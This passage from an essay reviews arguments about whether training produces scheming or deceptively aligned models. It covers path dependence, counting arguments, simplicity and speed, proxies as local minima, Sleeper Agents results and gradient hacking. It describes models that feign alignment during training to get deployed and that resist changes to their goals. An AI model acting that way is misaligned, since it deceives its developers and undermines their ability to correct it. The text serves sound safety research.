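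Several kinds of system could earn full reward in a version of the coin game where the coin moves. One pursues the coin in each level. Another pursues the reward itself and collects the coin to get it. A schemer might aim to get as many coins as possible over all time, and collect them in training so that its developers will deploy it. If the coin never moves, a system that always moves right also earns full reward, and it needs no knowledge of training to do so.

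### Early proxies or final simplicity

*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (Xu, 2020) traces the idea to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which called it deceptive alignment. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) argues that the case for expecting it takes two forms, depending on how much the path of training matters. Both forms assume that training includes enough adversarial examples (situations chosen to expose proxies) that a model can do well only if it fully understands the intended goal.

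If path dependence is high, the argument follows the order in which a model learns. It first picks up rough proxies for what training rewards, such as "go right". Improving a proxy brings smaller and smaller gains, while a better understanding of the world keeps raising the reward, so the model probably learns how its training works before its proxies are perfect. At that point, it knows more about what training rewards than its goals reflect.

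Gradient descent could close this gap by tying the model's goal to its knowledge of what the developers want. Hubinger thinks this takes many corrections, because the model can latch on to the wrong thing, as a duckling does when it follows the first creature it sees. He argues that turning the existing proxy into a long-term goal takes fewer steps. For example, a model that wants coins for ever can work out that it should do whatever training rewards for now. The proxy then "crystallises", because replacing it with another long-term goal would not change the model's behaviour in training.

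According to Xu, proxies improve slowly because when a proxy agrees with the intended goal in 99 per cent of cases, only the other 1 per cent provide a gradient against it. Developers can strengthen this gradient by making such cases more common in training, but Xu replies that these cases would also reward a schemer for understanding the intended goal better.

If path dependence is low, every training run ends in the kind of model that the inductive bias favours. For this case, Hubinger compared the final models by simplicity, which he thought favoured schemers, and by speed, which counted against them. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but expected deception whether it was low or high.

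#### Evidence for and against path dependence

Hubinger cites the BERT models that generalised differently after the same fine-tuning as evidence for high path dependence. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, in which a network learns the exact rule for an arithmetic task long after it has fitted the training examples, and Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling. Carlsmith points out that the BERT result is compatible with random sampling, since different random draws also give different networks.

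He therefore separates three questions: whether a different random start changes the result, whether a slightly different recipe changes it, and whether it matters that training builds a model in small steps. Wheels seem hard to evolve, however often evolution runs, perhaps because no series of small, useful changes leads to one. Similarly, every training run could end with the same goal, even though a method that jumped straight to a solution would have found a different one.

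Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, propose eight properties for experimenters to test. Results described earlier bear on most of them:

| Property | Sign of high path dependence | Evidence from smaller systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | Different seeds give different behaviour | Large for BERT on word order, small for the coin agents |
| Sensitivity to the set-up | Small changes to the recipe alter the result | Different optimisers gave different forecasts with similar errors |
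| Distinct clusters | Models fall into a few types | Fine-tuned text classifiers did |
| Stability of clusters | A slightly altered model returns to its type | Loss barriers between those classifiers suggest this but do not show it |
| Prediction from mid-training | The half-trained model reveals the final one | Under the logistic loss, the four-cue model can switch rules very late |
| Early interventions | Their effects last | Maze agents kept values from their first stage of training |
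| Survival of early circuits | Later training builds on them | Linear networks keep the patterns they learn first |
| No fixed formula for the bias | Prediction requires following training stage by stage | Proved for a single ReLU neuron, if the formula must be exact |

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties go together, but leave the question open. A commenter on their post argued that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others are not, so researchers should examine each process separately. The differences between the BERT models and the coin agents support this view. Another commenter suggested testing five publicly released GPT-2 training runs, each with 600 saved checkpoints, to see when the runs diverge and whether they converge again.

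High path dependence would make early intervention more useful, because developers could inspect a model's goals before it could hide them and expect the results to still hold later. It would also mean that two laboratories using almost the same training procedure could produce models with different goals.

### Whether small steps lead to scheming

Carlsmith makes the path-based case more explicit with the "nearest max-reward goal" argument. The argument is that when a model becomes aware of its situation, its goal probably does not yet earn full reward, but it already has the knowledge it needs to play along with training. The easiest change that would earn full reward is to make the model a schemer, so training makes that change.

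Most of the dispute concerns the claim that the easiest change to a model's goal would be one that leads to scheming. A great many long-term goals would motivate scheming, so one of them is likely to be close to whatever goal the model already has. But reaching any of them may require the same difficult step, such as extending the model's goal beyond the episode. Earlier training has also brought the model close to goals that don't involve scheming. If its goal is to collect round gold things, correcting that goal to collecting gold coins may be as small a change as extending it to all of time.

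The comparison also depends on how the model stores its goals. If it has one component that specifies the goal and another that plans how to reach it, changing the first redirects all the planning. Carlsmith thinks goals are more likely to consist of many overlapping habits and rules of thumb. Training has fitted these to results within the episode, so redirecting them all to a distant aim would be a larger change than adjusting them to a slightly different aim within the episode.

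His main objection is that gradient descent moves to the nearest suitable goal only if small changes in that direction already raise the reward. To illustrate, let a be how much the model cares about results after the episode, and b how well its planning connects those results with doing well in training. Suppose that neither helps without the other, and that together they add ab to the reward. At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero, as at the saddle in the two-weight example. From small positive values, a and b grow exponentially. If scheming needs four such parts instead of two, and each starts at 0.01, they take about 5,000 units of time to reach 0.5 instead of 3.9, according to the earlier table for chains of small weights.

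A model that cares about the distant future may also sometimes give up reward within the episode. If it gives up k for each unit of a, the contribution becomes ab − ka, and its slope with respect to a is b − k. Training then reduces a while b is below k. But if the model has already learned to plan well for other reasons, b may exceed k from the start, in which case each small increase in a raises the reward.

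The objection is therefore strong if training must build the planning along with the goal. Hubinger assumes that the planning already exists, which would make the objection weak. Carlsmith considers the objection relatively strong but does not rule out a gradual route, since people have wrongly thought that eyes could not evolve in small steps.

The objection does not apply if a long-term goal arises for some other reason before the model starts to scheme, for example because developers train it on tasks that last for months. Once such a model becomes aware of its situation, it can begin to scheme without a change to its goal. Until then, training penalises the goal whenever it reduces reward within the episode, so developers could look for it with adversarial examples. Carlsmith notes that developers may not think of every such goal or know when awareness begins, and that a model pretrained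 on text may already be close to awareness.

### Counting goals

The counting argument does not take into account the path that training takes. According to this argument, a model needs a fairly specific goal to earn full reward without scheming, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that earn full reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

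Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should only memorise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the functions that fit the training problems are right, on average, on 0.005 per cent of the others. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right, yet the trained network generalised. Networks that fit the training problems but fail on the rest exist, as Chiang and colleagues also found, but ordinary training does not produce them.

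They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we list "schemer" and "non-schemer", each gets 50 per cent. If we list a thousand scheming goals and one other, scheming gets 99.9 per cent.

Carlsmith had already doubted the strict version of the argument. Even if scheming goals outnumbered others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, 100 training steps could overcome those odds if each one halved the remaining candidates in the right direction. He relies on a looser version, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because a model could become a schemer in many ways, unless we know of a reason training would avoid it.

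Neural networks do not merely memorise, but in a reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith argues that this counts against scheming only if the bias that prevents memorisation also prevents scheming. He gives the analogy of guessing where a man named Bob had dinner in a city where most restaurants are Chinese. Learning that Bob plays golf, although the city has more cinemas than golf courses, tells us little about what he eats. Carlsmith says that direct evidence of a bias against scheming would matter much more than the merits of counting arguments.

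#### What to count

Hubinger replies that the count should cover programs, not functions. Suppose a coin flip determines each bit of a program, so that all programs beginning with the same k bits have a total probability of 2⁻ᵏ. A rule that takes 20 bits to specify then has a probability of 2⁻²⁰. If the code for memorising takes 40 bits, memorising has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, however many ways there are to fill in the answers to new problems. Generalisation is then about a million times more likely than memorisation.

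A simplicity prior can favour scheming even if each scheming goal is more complex than the intended one. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes 20 bits, that the instruction to pursue some long-term goal takes 15, and that specifying which long-term goal takes another 10. Each scheming goal then takes 25 bits and is 1/32 as probable as the intended goal. But all the scheming goals together have a probability of 2⁻¹⁵, which is 32 times that of the intended goal.

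The calculation is valid for programs written by coin flips. Belrose answers that this distribution already strongly favors short programs, so it does not treat all programs as equally likely, and that there is no reason to expect the reasoning to apply to neural networks.

The experiments on the volume hypothesis suggest that a count closer to actual networks would use the share of random weight settings that produce each kind of behaviour. Networks found by guess and check did far better than chance on new digits, so random weights favour functions that generalise. The comparison with memorising therefore refutes a count that treats all functions equally, but not one based on weights. But nobody has measured what share of weight settings would produce schemers, and SGD did not simply follow these shares in the small networks tested.

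Belrose and Pope also question whether networks have goals that can be counted. In their view, a network learns habits that depend on context, and a goal is a short description that people give of the resulting behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that more search would lead the system to plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room for ever without operating, but would not make it plot against patients or lawyers.

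The example shows that a measure used inside a system need not be the goal that best describes the system's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about systems that plan flexibly over long periods. Carlsmith replies that people sometimes act on goals they represent explicitly, as when someone buys a ticket to New York to go there. He adds that his argument concerns models that are goal-directed to the same degree.

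### Simplicity and speed

Hubinger also argues that an individual schemer can be simpler than a model with the intended goal. He divides a model into world knowledge, a search procedure and an objective, and assumes the first two are the same for every kind of model. A schemer can have whichever long-term objective is shortest to describe, while the intended objective may be long and complicated.

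Carlsmith estimates how many fewer parameters a schemer could need because its goal is simpler. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer needs these concepts anyway to know what training rewards. A simpler goal could therefore reduce only the parameters that connect a concept to the model's motivation, and that connection may take no more parameters for honesty than for paperclips.

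Belrose and Pope object that "simple" often just means "likely", which makes the argument circular. If it means something else, we need evidence that training favours that kind of simplicity. They cite the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it was no longer supervised. The experiments with digits and photographs do show a strong preference for simple cues, but they measured the boundary between classes of images, so we can learn little from them about the length of an objective.

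Any pressure in training towards faster computation counts against schemers, because they have to work out that playing along serves their goal and check whether it is time to stop. Hubinger doubts this will help much, since developers build larger models to get better results from the additional computation, and networks just large enough to fit their training data often generalise worst.

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger cited experimental evidence on whether training removes unnecessary deceptive reasoning. He and his colleagues had found in *Sleeper Agents* that training removed such reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Another participant objected that the experimenters had deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into the models, so the result concerns whether such behaviour persists, not whether it arises. Hubinger agreed that he and his colleagues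 had not observed naturally occurring deception.

Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning scheming requires is a larger disadvantage than any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals, so a direct comparison of finished models would favour non-schemers. He concludes that schemers are most likely to arise if a model happens to acquire a suitable goal early and training then gets stuck at a local maximum of reward.

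### Is a proxy a local minimum?

People often describe a persistent proxy as a local maximum of reward, which corresponds to a local minimum of the loss. This description can be right, but the proxy's persistence alone does not show that it is.

A proxy that earns full reward in training is not a spurious local minimum, because no other policy does better. It is one of many equally good solutions, like pure "go right" in the coin game's scoring program, and no gradient pushes training away from it. The set-up's inductive bias then influences which solution training reaches, as it did with the coin agents and the digit-photograph networks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem implies that much the same can happen when levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare rather than absent.

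If the proxy earns less than full reward, its persistence needs another explanation. Suppose that a fraction ε of the training examples show a move that leads right but away from the coin, with a target score of 0. The only solution with zero loss is now to go to the coin. Let the two cues have the same scale, and start training from a program that goes right and gives the coin almost no weight. The kind of point it starts near depends on how the program computes each cue's weight:

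- If each cue has a single weight, the slope at "go right" is ε, so it is not a critical point.
- If each cue's weight is a product of two trained weights, there is a strict saddle close to "go right", with a downward curvature of about ε.
- If it is a product of three, the nearby saddle is not strict.
- If the program detects the coin with a single ReLU and that ReLU is dead, training settles at a spurious local minimum with a loss of ½ε(1 − ε).

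In the first three cases, gradient flow eventually abandons the proxy. These are the approximate times until the score of a move that only leads right has halved, if the coin's weight starts at 0.001 and the factors of each product are equal:

| Trained weights per cue | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 950 | 9,500 |

With ε = 0.001, the loss at "go right" is only about 0.0005, so developers could easily think training had finished. They would see the same thing at the spurious minimum, where more training would not help. They could tell the two apart by making the informative examples more common. This speeds up the change in the first three cases but does not revive a dead ReLU.

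Reinforcement learning can make the wait much longer, because a model learns about an alternative only by trying it. Suppose a model follows the intended goal with probability 0.001 and otherwise follows a proxy, and that the intended goal earns a reward of 1 and the proxy 0.99. The expected gradient is then a hundredth of what it would be if the proxy earned nothing. The time the model takes to reach a probability of 0.5 of following the intended goal therefore rises from 1,013 units to about 101,000, even though there is no local maximum along the way.

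Results from larger networks suggest that genuine local minima are possible but probably not the usual explanation. The benefits of extra width, the low-loss paths between trained image classifiers and the negative curvature that persists in language-model pretraining are all evidence against them, but Boursier and Flammarion's theorem shows that width alone does not rule them out. Most of these results concern training from random weights, but a model that acquires a proxy in one stage of training starts the next from weights far from random. We can infer little from the theorems about how easily such a model can move away from the proxy.

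The same distinctions apply to a schemer. If it earns exactly as much reward as a model with the intended goal, it is on a plateau, where its goal can drift. If its extra reasoning lowers its reward, it is at a local maximum only if no small change to its weights would raise the reward. Otherwise training gradually changes it, and Carlsmith considers the possibility that these changes would turn it into a model that simply wants reward.

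A schemer might also try to create a local maximum on purpose, a strategy known as gradient hacking. In Xu's example, a model that wants to "eat apples" multiplies numbers in its calculations by one tenth of the number of characters in its goal. The phrase has ten characters, so nothing changes at first. If training changed the goal to a twelve-character phrase, those numbers would be 20 per cent too large and performance would drop.

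This protects the goal only if training changes nothing else. In the two-weight example, changing a alone raises the loss at every minimum, but changing a and b together along the curve ab = 1 does not. Training could likewise change the goal and correct the numbers at the same time, unless the model had blocked every such combination. Carlsmith thinks such methods would be quite difficult in general, though more powerful models would be more likely to manage them.
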